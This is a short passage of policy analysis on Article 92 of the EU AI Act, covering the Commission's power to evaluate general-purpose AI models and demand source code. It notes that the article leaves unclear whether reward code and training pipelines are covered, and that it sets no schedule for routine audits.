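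The European Union's legal powers could reach further. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance or investigate serious risks, and can appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including through source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The article does not specify whether "source code" includes the reward code and data pipelines used in training. Even if it does, the article sets no schedule for evaluations, so the Commission could investigate a suspected flaw but would not have to run the regular audits needed to find flaws nobody suspects.
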